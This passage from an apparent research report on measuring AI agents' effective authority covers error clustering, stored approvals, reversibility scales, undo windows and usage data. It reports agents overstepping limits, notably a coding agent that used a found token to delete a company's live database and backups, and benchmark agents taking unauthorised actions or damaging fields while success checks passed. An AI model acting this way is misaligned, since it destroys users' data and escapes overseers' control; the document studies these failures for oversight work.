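The maximum shows how bad a night could be, but even a well-behaved agent makes mistakes, and the number of actions affects how likely they are. Let p be the chance that any one action is a harmful error. The chance that the action is correct is 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n actions are correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

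P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With an illustrative error rate of one in a thousand (p = 0.001), the results are:

| Actions | Average number of errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 600 (one night of refunds) | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 18,000 (30 nights of refunds) | 18 | Over 99.99% |

If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of error on each action, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error, not 100%. Runs average one error each, but the errors are spread unevenly across them. About 37% of runs contain no error, 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more.

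The formula can also be used to find the error rate needed to meet a target. If the shop wanted no more than a 5% chance of any error in a night of 600 refunds, the agent could average only about one error in 11,700 refunds. Few shops could verify a rate that low. A night without a mistake is only modest evidence of an error rate below 1 in 200, because an agent with that rate would still have such a night about one time in twenty. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 by the same standard, the shop would need about 3,000 correct refunds in a row, or five full nights.

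### When errors are not independent

An AI agent's errors are unlikely to be independent. The same model handles every request with the same instructions and data, so whatever causes one error is likely to cause others.

METR's results give some idea of how strongly failures can cluster. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. It succeeded on all six attempts at around a third of these tasks and failed on all six at another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The pattern may be different for refunds, but an agent that misreads a type of request once will probably misread it again.

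Two versions of the refund agent show how much this matters. Both issue 600 refunds a night with p = 0.001. In the first, errors are independent. In the second, a shared fault, such as a corrupted price list, makes every refund wrong on one night in a thousand, and no errors occur on other nights.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors a night | 0.6 | 0.6 |
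| Chance of at least one error in a night | 45% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more errors in a night | About one in a billion | 0.1% |

The formula greatly overstates how often the second agent has a bad night and gives almost no indication of how bad that night will be. An analyst who knew only the average error rate could not tell the two agents apart.

If every action has the same error rate p, the chance of at least one error in n actions is no lower than p, because the first action alone carries that risk, and no higher than n × p, the average number of errors. These limits hold however the errors are related. For the refund agent's night, the chance is therefore between 0.1% and 60%. This wide range is appropriate when nobody has measured how the errors cluster.

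Correlation makes total limits more useful, because the $2,000 total still limits the loss if the agent attempts 600 wrong refunds in one night. It also makes a second copy of the same model less useful as a check, since the copy may make the same mistake. And p can change if a customer finds wording that gets an undeserved refund, because that customer and others will use it again.

### Authority that changes during the work

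The calculations above treat an agent's permissions as fixed, but both the permissions and the reasons for them can change while the agent works. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines when permission given to an earlier version of an agent should still count, if the agent remembers past work, acquires tools and revises its own procedures.

Their account starts from a task's "authority need", which depends on the plans that could complete the task. Any set of effects that allows at least one such plan is sufficient, and there may be no single smallest set. For example, one plan might require access to a secret on the user's computer while another requires a remote service, and neither plan needs less than the other in any simple sense.

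The authority an agent needs can increase, decrease or change in kind. If a coding agent replaces a local testing program with one that reports to a remote service, it needs more authority, because every plan now has to send data over the network. If it learns to do a networked check locally, it may need less. The need can also change even if the agent does not. An agent that has been editing and testing code on one machine needs a new kind of authority once it has to publish the result. Monitoring only for changes to the agent's tools would miss this.

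Zhang and Zhang would have the user's grant fix two boundaries in advance. The ceiling B is the set of all effects the agent could ever have under the grant. The other boundary is a list of the kinds of change the grant can survive, such as a routine update to the agent's memory. If any other kind of change occurs, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is harmless. While the grant survives, the authority in force at time *t* is:

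P<sub>t</sub> = (authority proposed at time *t*) ∩ B

The software may always reduce P<sub>t</sub>, but may increase it only if the evidence meets conditions in the grant. Only the user can replace B. This resembles Shajari's ceiling but adds an explicit rule for when the whole grant lapses.

An agent may be able to influence the evidence, for instance by running the tests meant to show it is reliable. Zhang and Zhang therefore argue that such evidence can help decide how much authority is in force but can't support a security guarantee tighter than B. If the agent can produce the evidence that unlocks more authority, an estimate of its effective authority should include everything up to the ceiling, however little is in force today. A lower estimate is justified only if unlocking more authority requires something the agent can't provide by itself, such as a fresh signature from a person.

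Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings users have set. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects, and that delegation only narrows authority. These conditions are demanding, and the proposal is a formal model without measurements. They suggest that a first experiment should record how often old grants persist, a changed agent exceeds its original effects, harmless changes suspend a grant, and users have to authorise the agent again.

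Their form of lease is the most useful idea here for measuring duration. It is a temporary grant of authority for a particular goal and phase of the work. The lease lists the resources and kinds of effect it covers, and sets a budget of protected actions instead of the deadline many systems would use. It ends when the agent uses up the budget or when somebody revokes or suspends it.

A lease for 20 refunds, like the use-limited tokens that Tallam describes, would limit the refund agent to $2,000 however fast it worked. But an action budget doesn't run out while the agent is idle. If the agent used 15 of its 20 refunds and the shop then forgot about it, the last five would still be available months later, as long as the agent had a valid credential. Deadlines and action budgets cover different risks, and Zhang and Zhang note that a lease can include both.

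### Approvals that accumulate

Many agents now keep information from one session to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on such agents and include permissions and credentials among the things they retain. They point out that a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and observe that language-model agents lack run-time enforcement that would stop an expired permission from authorising a tool call. They also find more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on how they govern it or give it up. Because the survey covers research on agents, it doesn't show how many deployed agents hold old permissions.

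Stored approvals can accumulate even when nobody intends to give the agent more power. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after 64 ordinary tasks, stored approvals covered 84% of the actions that initially required approval in Gemini CLI, 12% in Codex and 11% in OpenCode.

An estimate of an agent's authority made on its first day can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the agent's settings page looks the same. Each stored approval removes a person from some of the groups that AuthorityLens counts. Suppose the shop's manager approves one refund of $500, and the software saves this as approval for all refunds up to $500. The agent no longer needs the manager for a refund of that size. At 60 refunds an hour for ten hours, with no total limit, the most it can pay out in a night rises from $60,000 to $300,000.

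## Judging whether an action can be undone

A night of wrong refunds costs the shop very little if it can cancel them all in the morning, and up to $60,000 if it can't. Counting the actions an agent can take lets the analyst estimate only the loss before any repairs. To estimate the loss that would remain, the analyst also has to judge which effects somebody could reverse.

### What "reversible" leaves open

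Actions described as reversible can differ in who can undo them, what can be restored, how long that remains possible, what it takes, and which effects remain. In the refund example, whose figures are again illustrative, the shop's staff have to cancel the refund because the agent has no tool for doing so. They can recover the money for two hours after the refund is issued. Each cancellation takes some of their time, and the customer may still have an email saying that the money is on its way.

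*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that rates agents' tools by how recoverable their effects are, sets three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may not be enough to undo an action. If an agent overwrites a price, the log will show the old one, but the agent may have no permission to change it back, and customers may already have ordered at the wrong price.

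When an action can't be fully reversed, it may still be possible to compensate for it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the examples of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee and sending a correction after a mistaken email. They borrow the idea from 1980s database research, which paired steps in a long transaction with further steps that could offset them. They add that once an agent has acted, a better model can't make compensation easier, since planning can't unsend an email. Only a change to the tools can, such as adding a way to cancel to a payment service.

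### Restoring the data and undoing the consequence

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) defines reversibility by both whether the data can be restored and whether the real-world consequences can be undone. A deleted file that is still in the recycle bin passes both tests. A message that someone has read fails the second, because the reader can't be made to forget it. A confidential document posted on a public website also fails the second, even if its owner removes it, because copies have already spread.

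Reversibility is one of six properties that AURA-Eval, a set of 1,249 test items for agents, varies while holding the rest of a scenario as constant as possible. One variation might replace a tool that moves files to a bin with one that erases them. AURA-Eval treats permanence separately from sensitivity, so permanently deleting unimportant cache files counts as highly irreversible even though it hardly matters. Conversely, Waghmare and Sufi note that an action somebody can compensate for may do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

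*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes software for agents that operate other programs through the screen. Its rollback window marks every effect that the software can't automatically compensate for, because users might otherwise believe that the undo button reverses everything.

Restoring old data can also destroy newer data. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the changes kept the second writer's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not change the file when both writers had edited the same line. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its original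 state exactly, so a check that only compared those two states would have missed the lost row.

A rating attached to "close tab" can't capture whether the action can be undone, because that depends on the browser and the kind of text field. When a tab containing unsaved text was closed and reopened, the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

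### Three scales applied to five actions

Analysts often need to rate hundreds of tools quickly, and several recent papers offer scales for this. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three tiers to decide which tools an agent should see at each step. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, rate the irreversibility of agent skills from 0 to 3. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. All three scales are ordinal, so they give the order of the ratings but not the size of the differences between them.

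| Scale | Levels |
|---|---|
| Iyer and Suresh Babu | **Low:** only reads, or affects only the agent's own working state. **Medium:** changes the user's data reversibly or with limited reach. **High:** is irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfers value |
| Hossain and colleagues | **0:** only reads. **1:** has a clear undo. **2:** changes shared data, with only partial rollback. **3:** is permanent, such as a deletion, sent message, payment or published post |
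| Waghmare and Sufi | **R0:** changes nothing outside. **R1:** is exactly restorable. **R2:** is compensable at a known, limited cost. **R3:** needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair. **R4:** is irreversible |

The next table applies these definitions to five actions. The ratings depend on an interpretation of the published wording, which another analyst might read differently.

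| Action | Iyer and Suresh Babu | Hossain and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Low | 0 | R0 |
| Move a file to another folder | Medium | 1 | R1 |
| Delete a file that stays in a bin for 30 days | High | 3, as a deletion | R1 if the agent can restore it, R3 if only an administrator can |
| Share a confidential folder with an outsider through a link that the owner can revoke | High | 1, if revoking the link counts as an undo | R4 |
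| Issue a refund that the shop can cancel for two hours | High | 3, as a payment | R2 if the agent can cancel it, R3 if only staff can |

The scales agree on reading and moving, but not on the deleted file and the shared folder. Hossain and colleagues' wording makes the deletion worse, Waghmare and Sufi's makes the sharing worse, and Iyer and Suresh Babu's tiers don't distinguish between the two. The scales measure different things, so converting one set of numbers to another would not resolve the disagreement.

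Hossain and colleagues base their ratings mainly on the type of operation. For example, they give a skill that cleans an inbox a score of 3 because "deletion is irreversible", although many email services keep deleted messages in a bin. Iyer and Suresh Babu combine reversibility with visibility and the transfer of value. This suits their purpose of deciding which tools to hide, but it makes "High" a poor guide to whether somebody can repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi's classes are the most useful of the three for measuring authority because they consider who would undo the change and whether anyone outside has seen it.

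Iyer and Suresh Babu's classes are still hard to apply consistently. With help from an AI system, Sufi reviewed 150 tools from their draft registry and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 lower. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it. The pair's two annotators also disagreed sometimes, for example about whether changing a calendar event belongs in the top tier if it could move a legal deadline. They settled disputes by choosing the higher rating.

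Rounding up is sensible for a tool that nobody has examined, but it causes a problem when the rating determines which actions need approval. If every deletion counts as permanent, people will receive many requests about files they could easily restore, and they may stop reading the requests.

Labels from a tool's developer don't settle whether an action can be undone either. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted those labels to their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the class in their registry for 118 of them. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. The labels would have let 20 tools run without the approval required under the registry, and would have required approval for 41 that could run without it under the registry. Since the registry consists of draft judgements, these figures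 measure disagreement, not errors by developers.

### Why some reads are irreversible

All three scales put reading at the bottom, and Zhai and colleagues say that a read never needs a rollback. A read does leave the data source unchanged, but it also copies the information to one more place, and that copying may need to be undone.

Some read actions also disclose information. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain text that the agent chose. An agent that has read a customer's phone number could fetch a page whose address ends in that number. The site's operator would then have the number, even though a permission list would classify both actions as reads.

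Other reads only make a later disclosure possible. If the refund agent reads a customer's record and stops, the shop can clear the agent's working memory, but this doesn't help once the agent has emailed the record to someone else. The analyst therefore has to rate the read together with the channels through which the agent could still send the record.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule based on this idea. Once an agent has read data, their software treats every later call that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Asking for approval before every write would have covered 18 of those actions, and the new rule covered all 29. It covered the other 11 only because it treats web retrieval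 as a way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. Because the test replayed old logs, it doesn't show whether a person would have refused the requests.

Whether staff can compensate for a leak depends on the type of information. They can make a leaked password useless by replacing it before anyone uses it, but a customer's medical history can't be replaced.

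### Relative reachability

A formal account of irreversibility came from research on side effects, the needless damage an agent might do while carrying out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with agents that learn by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. They wanted to discourage damage without listing everything an agent might break, so they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

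total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much the penalty counts.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can reach state y from state x, and 0 if it can't. (The full definition also allows for chance and for how long the journey takes.) The unreachability penalty is then:

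d = 1 − R(s; s′)

This gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since the agent can't return to the baseline in either case. After the first vase, it has no reason to be careful with the rest. Krakovna and colleagues instead counted how many states the agent had put out of reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all possible states x:

d = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

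Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. The room has eight possible states.

| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The relative reachability penalty rises with each vase the agent breaks, but by less each time. In a room with many vases, breaking the tenth would add only about 0.001, so the penalty measures lost possibilities rather than the value of what the agent broke.

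The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including a person eating a plate of sushi. If it is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step, and projected both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

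They tested these penalties in gridworlds, simulations with a handful of squares. The average requires a list of every possible state, which nobody can make for a company's email system, so it has no direct use in an audit. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a later method called attainable utility preservation generalised the idea by measuring how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. The paper's own method accepts any scoring function and adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

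*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on whether a language-model agent's actions can be undone has mostly relied on tests of finished agents, along with guards that check each tool call. *POLAR* (2026) is one of these guards. It searches for steps that would undo a proposed sequence of calls and scores each step. An exact inverse gets its full assigned weight, and a compensating action gets that weight reduced by whatever it fails to recover. An undo that depends on a condition scores zero if the condition no longer holds. External side effects also score zero. *POLAR* needs annotated tools instead of a map of all possible states, but its result depends on the quality of those annotations.

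### A database and its backups

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but about nine seconds later the live database and its volume-level backups were gone, including three months of reservations.

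In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account of the incident. The agent had found a Railway access token on the user's machine, and the token covered everything in the account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately and deleted the backups too.

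PocketOS had two protections against losing its data, but neither worked for the way the agent deleted it. The 48-hour window for undoing deletions applied only to those made through the website. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so anyone who could delete the data could delete the backups with the same command. A deletion that should have been reversible appeared permanent to PocketOS, and its staff began rebuilding what they could by hand.

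The data could be recovered because Railway keeps separate off-site disaster copies, according to Abdelwahab, and the agent's token couldn't destroy them. Railway's chief executive told Leib that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane announced the recovery on 26 April, a day after publishing a post that already described 30 hours of disruption. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as an admission of some blame.

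PocketOS couldn't have counted on that rescue. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer, antjanlaban, reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread records no recovery and doesn't show whether anyone checked the off-site copies.

For each backup, an analyst should check which credentials can delete it. If one credential can delete both the data and the backup, the two count as a single copy. The analyst should also look up the undo window on every route the agent could take and use the shortest. For PocketOS, the shortest window was zero, even though the website advertised 48 hours.

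### The refund agent's undo window

An undo window helps only if somebody discovers the mistake before it closes. Suppose a shop can cancel a refund for two hours after issue, and its agent can pay out $6,000 an hour for ten hours, or $60,000 in total. If the manager discovers the problem when the run ends, only the last two hours of refunds, worth $12,000, can still be cancelled, and the other $48,000 cannot. If the manager discovers it within two hours of the first refund and acts at once, all the refunds can be cancelled.

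Let q be the amount paid out per hour, T the time for which the agent keeps paying, C the time from the first wrong payment until the shop cancels, and U the undo window. Then:

amount beyond recall = q × max(0, min(T, C − U))

The table assumes that the manager stops the agent and cancels every open refund at the moment of discovery.

| Discovery after | Paid out | Still cancellable | Beyond recall |
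|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 4 hours | $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 6 hours | $36,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 10 hours | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |

If nobody notices until two hours after the run has ended, the shop can recover nothing. While the agent is running, noticing an hour sooner saves as much as extending the undo window by an hour. The shop could set an alarm on unusual refunds or arrange for the payment service to hold each refund until morning, whichever is cheaper.

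Actions can become final while people are still responding to a problem. In the earlier example, the shop took 2.75 hours to stop the agent. If it starts cancelling refunds only then, those from the first 45 minutes are already final. The shop loses $4,500, even though the manager noticed the problem after two hours, within the undo window.

The limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours cuts the amount that can't be reversed from $48,000 to $2,000, but raises the share from 80% to 100%. The share rises because the agent could reach the limit in 20 minutes, so all of its refunds would be final long before morning. Reporting only the percentage would make the safer arrangement look worse.

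### How reversible actions become irreversible together

A deleted database can be restored from its backup, and a deleted backup can be recreated from the database, but deleting both is permanent. Relative reachability assigns this loss to the second deletion. The database and the backup can each be present or absent, which gives four states. While at least one copy remains, someone can reach all four by copying or deleting, so deleting the first copy scores 0, whichever copy it is. Deleting the second makes three of the four states unreachable and scores 0.75.

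Rating each tool separately can't show this. Zhai and colleagues describe a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of its tools that only read or have an exact undo. An analyst who rated these two deletions one at a time would call both reversible and give the task a ratio of 1. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that their tiers have the same weakness, since a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in a sequence. The analyst has to check whether the agent can remove whatever each undo depends on.

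Repeating a reversible action can make it irreversible, just as combining different actions can. Suppose a service keeps the 50 most recent versions of a document. Anyone can reverse a single edit, but an agent that saves the document 50 times pushes the original out of the history.

Undoing a large number of actions also takes work, and deadlines keep passing while people do it. When the refund agent finishes its ten-hour run, 120 refunds can still be cancelled, but one becomes final every minute. If an employee needs two minutes to cancel each refund, the shop can cancel only 60 in time. The other 60 add $6,000 to the loss, bringing it to $54,000. A command that cancelled all 120 at once would avoid this, but it would also cancel any refunds that customers were owed.

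## Comparing estimated authority with what agents do

An estimate of effective authority describes what an agent could do, while its logs record what it did, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that on an ordinary night the refund agent issues 40 refunds averaging $30, for a total of $1,200, when it could have paid out $60,000. Two of those refunds, together worth $60, go to customers who returned their goods after the shop's deadline. The agent's instructions mention the deadline, but no software enforces it.

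That night involves three quantities, and each needs different evidence.

| Quantity | The refund agent's night | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority held | $60,000 | Settings, the graph of connections, and deliberate attempts to reach each outcome |
| Authority used | $1,200 | Logs, and a comparison of the affected systems before and after |
| Authority used outside the user's intention | $60 | The same records, plus a statement of what the user wanted |

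Let H be the set of outcomes the agent can bring about, U the set it did bring about, and I the set the user intended. Then:

U ⊆ H

unintended use = U − I

Logs can show that an estimate is too low. If the payment records contained a $500 refund that no manager had approved, the analyst would know that the estimate had missed a way to issue such refunds. Low spending in the logs doesn't prove an estimate too high, because unused permissions still count. The estimate would stay at $60,000 even if refunds came to only $1,200 a night for a year. Logs can also show how little a tighter limit would delay refunds. The limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours, for instance, wouldn't have delayed any that night.

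Tests can measure an agent's authority or its behaviour, which are easily confused. To measure authority, a tester tries to bring about an outcome in a copy of the system, as Chen and colleagues did for AuthorityLens. To measure behaviour, a tester gives the agent a task, leaves an improper option open and records whether the agent takes it. An agent that repeatedly declines the improper option has behaved well on those tasks, but its authority hasn't changed.

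### Anthropic's record of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured use on a large scale. Its data came from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, and from sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The API sample covers thousands of customers but only one call at a time, whereas the Claude Code data cover whole sessions of a single product.

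| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Claude Code | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
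| Calls from agents with an apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Calls with apparent human involvement | API | 73% |
| Calls that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |

A turn runs from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The 45-minute figure is the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, so it describes the most ambitious use of the product. The figure rose smoothly across model releases, from which Anthropic infers that growing trust, harder tasks and product changes probably contributed to the rise, along with the models' skill. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

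Experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may work well for code, which people can test and revert. But an interruption, unlike an approval, may come after the action, so an agent whose user has switched to watching can do something irreversible without the user's approval.

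People also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. They were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What the labels and single calls leave out

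Claude labeled each API call for whether it was irreversible and whether it involved a person. Anthropic's privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the share of calls that involved a person.

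A label can reflect only the text around a call, so it can miss that a customer reviews the agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see, or that the call is part of a test. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations.

Looking at calls in isolation also hides how agents combine them. The sample can't show whether an agent that read a confidential file then sent an email, or how the 8,000 or so irreversible calls are distributed. Those calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but if they were independent, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

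The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If an agent edits a file 99 times and then emails a customer in each run, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every run includes an irreversible call.

More fundamentally, these are all measures of use. A call that reads one record doesn't show whether the credential behind it could also delete the database. The 0.8% is a share of calls, so an analyst can't infer from it how many agents can do something irreversible.

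### Later figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has since published two updates on Claude Code. The first, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical prompt led to around ten actions, and some led to over 100. Users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions per prompt, while novices got five.

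This matters for anyone who treats the user's prompt as the limit of what the agent may do, because the prompt usually sets the goal and the agent chooses most of the files, commands and tools. The figures exclude non-interactive use, where nobody is present to send a second prompt.

The second update, from August 2026, includes data on settings, which reflect the authority agents hold more closely than their actions do. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also found that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A log of harmless sessions would not have shown how many users had removed this check.

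On 14 August, Anthropic replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The February figures on auto-approval predate this change.

### Scoring the changes an agent commits

Logs of an agent's actions don't necessarily show how much damage those actions did. Security tests have often recorded only whether an attack on an agent succeeded, so an attack that produced a badly worded draft counted the same as one that deleted a code repository. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that scores the changes that result.

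DamageFlow runs agents in simulated email, document, code and tool-registry environments and gives them malicious inputs. It compares the state of each environment before and after, ignoring the agent's explanation. Each unauthorised effect contributes to a Blast Radius Score, which depends on how sensitive the resource is, what the action did to it, how far the effect spread and how hard recovery would be.

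In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate of 20%, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. A company comparing only their success rates would have considered them equally safe. The exact factor depends on the weights given to the score's four components, so it doesn't mean that one agent would cost its owner 89 times as much. Protective software that checks calls before they change anything reduced the damage in the pilot while retaining 87.5% of the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks.

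*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also scores agents by comparing states, and never accepts the agent's report as evidence. Before the trials, the researchers planted known damage in every database system to confirm that their comparison would detect it. They scored separately the destructive commands that the agent issued, the commands that the database refused, the damage that occurred, and the losses that remained after attempted recovery. These distinctions are useful for measuring authority because a refused command shows what the agent attempted, but only a completed one proves that the agent could cause the outcome.

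Comparing states can reveal damage that other tests count as success. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused 20 instances of damage on the main task. In 18 of them, the agent had altered fields such as a description or a plan, but not the field that showed whether the task was complete. The standard success test checked only the goal, so it passed all 18. Across all the paper's reported results for this task, the share was lower, at 19 of 39.

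Both methods can miss a leak, because a leak can leave the database unchanged. The database researchers planned to measure leaks of protected rows, but their scoring software never included that measure. To find a leaked customer record, the shop would have to examine the refund agent's outgoing messages.

### Going beyond the user's instruction

Measuring unintended use requires knowing what the user intended, and a short instruction leaves a lot unsaid. To address this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they turned these cases into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks.

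Each task has an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of specific actions that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post a reply through the user's account. The test environment deliberately makes the improper action possible, so only the agent's choice prevents it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers where the boundary is.

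Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs in all. Agents took at least one listed improper action in 19.2% of these runs.

| Comparison | Rate of overstepping |
|---|---|
| Best and worst of 24 configurations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
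| Improper action with and without direct harm, in matched tasks | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious input and ordinary pressure, in matched tasks | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent did and did not consult the user before completion | 14.0% and 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions was not statistically significant. Tasks in which the improper action did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the overstepping, and a test that measured only damage would miss these cases. Completing a task did not mean the agent had stayed within bounds, since 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs (19.1%) included an improper action.

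Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after adjustment for the model, harness, effort and domain. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, because agents may be more likely to ask on tasks where the boundary is easier to see.

Zhang and colleagues built every task in their test around a known way for agents to overstep. Everyday work contains fewer opportunities to overstep, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised is too strong. The test also misses any improper actions that are not on its list. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

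The benchmark also shows why measuring how often agents overstep can't substitute for measuring their authority. The improper action was possible in every configuration, yet the rate of overstepping varied by a factor of about two and a half. Changing only the harness changed the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in about 14% of runs on two harnesses and 18.9% on the third.

There is less evidence from real use. In its August update, Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are more likely to contain something harmful, so these rates don't apply to all sessions. Users also chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been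 doing different work.

### Using more power than the task needs

An agent can stay within its permissions and instructions but still choose a more powerful method than the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have broader access, make more lasting changes or skip a safeguard. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the standard personnel form or write directly to the employee database.

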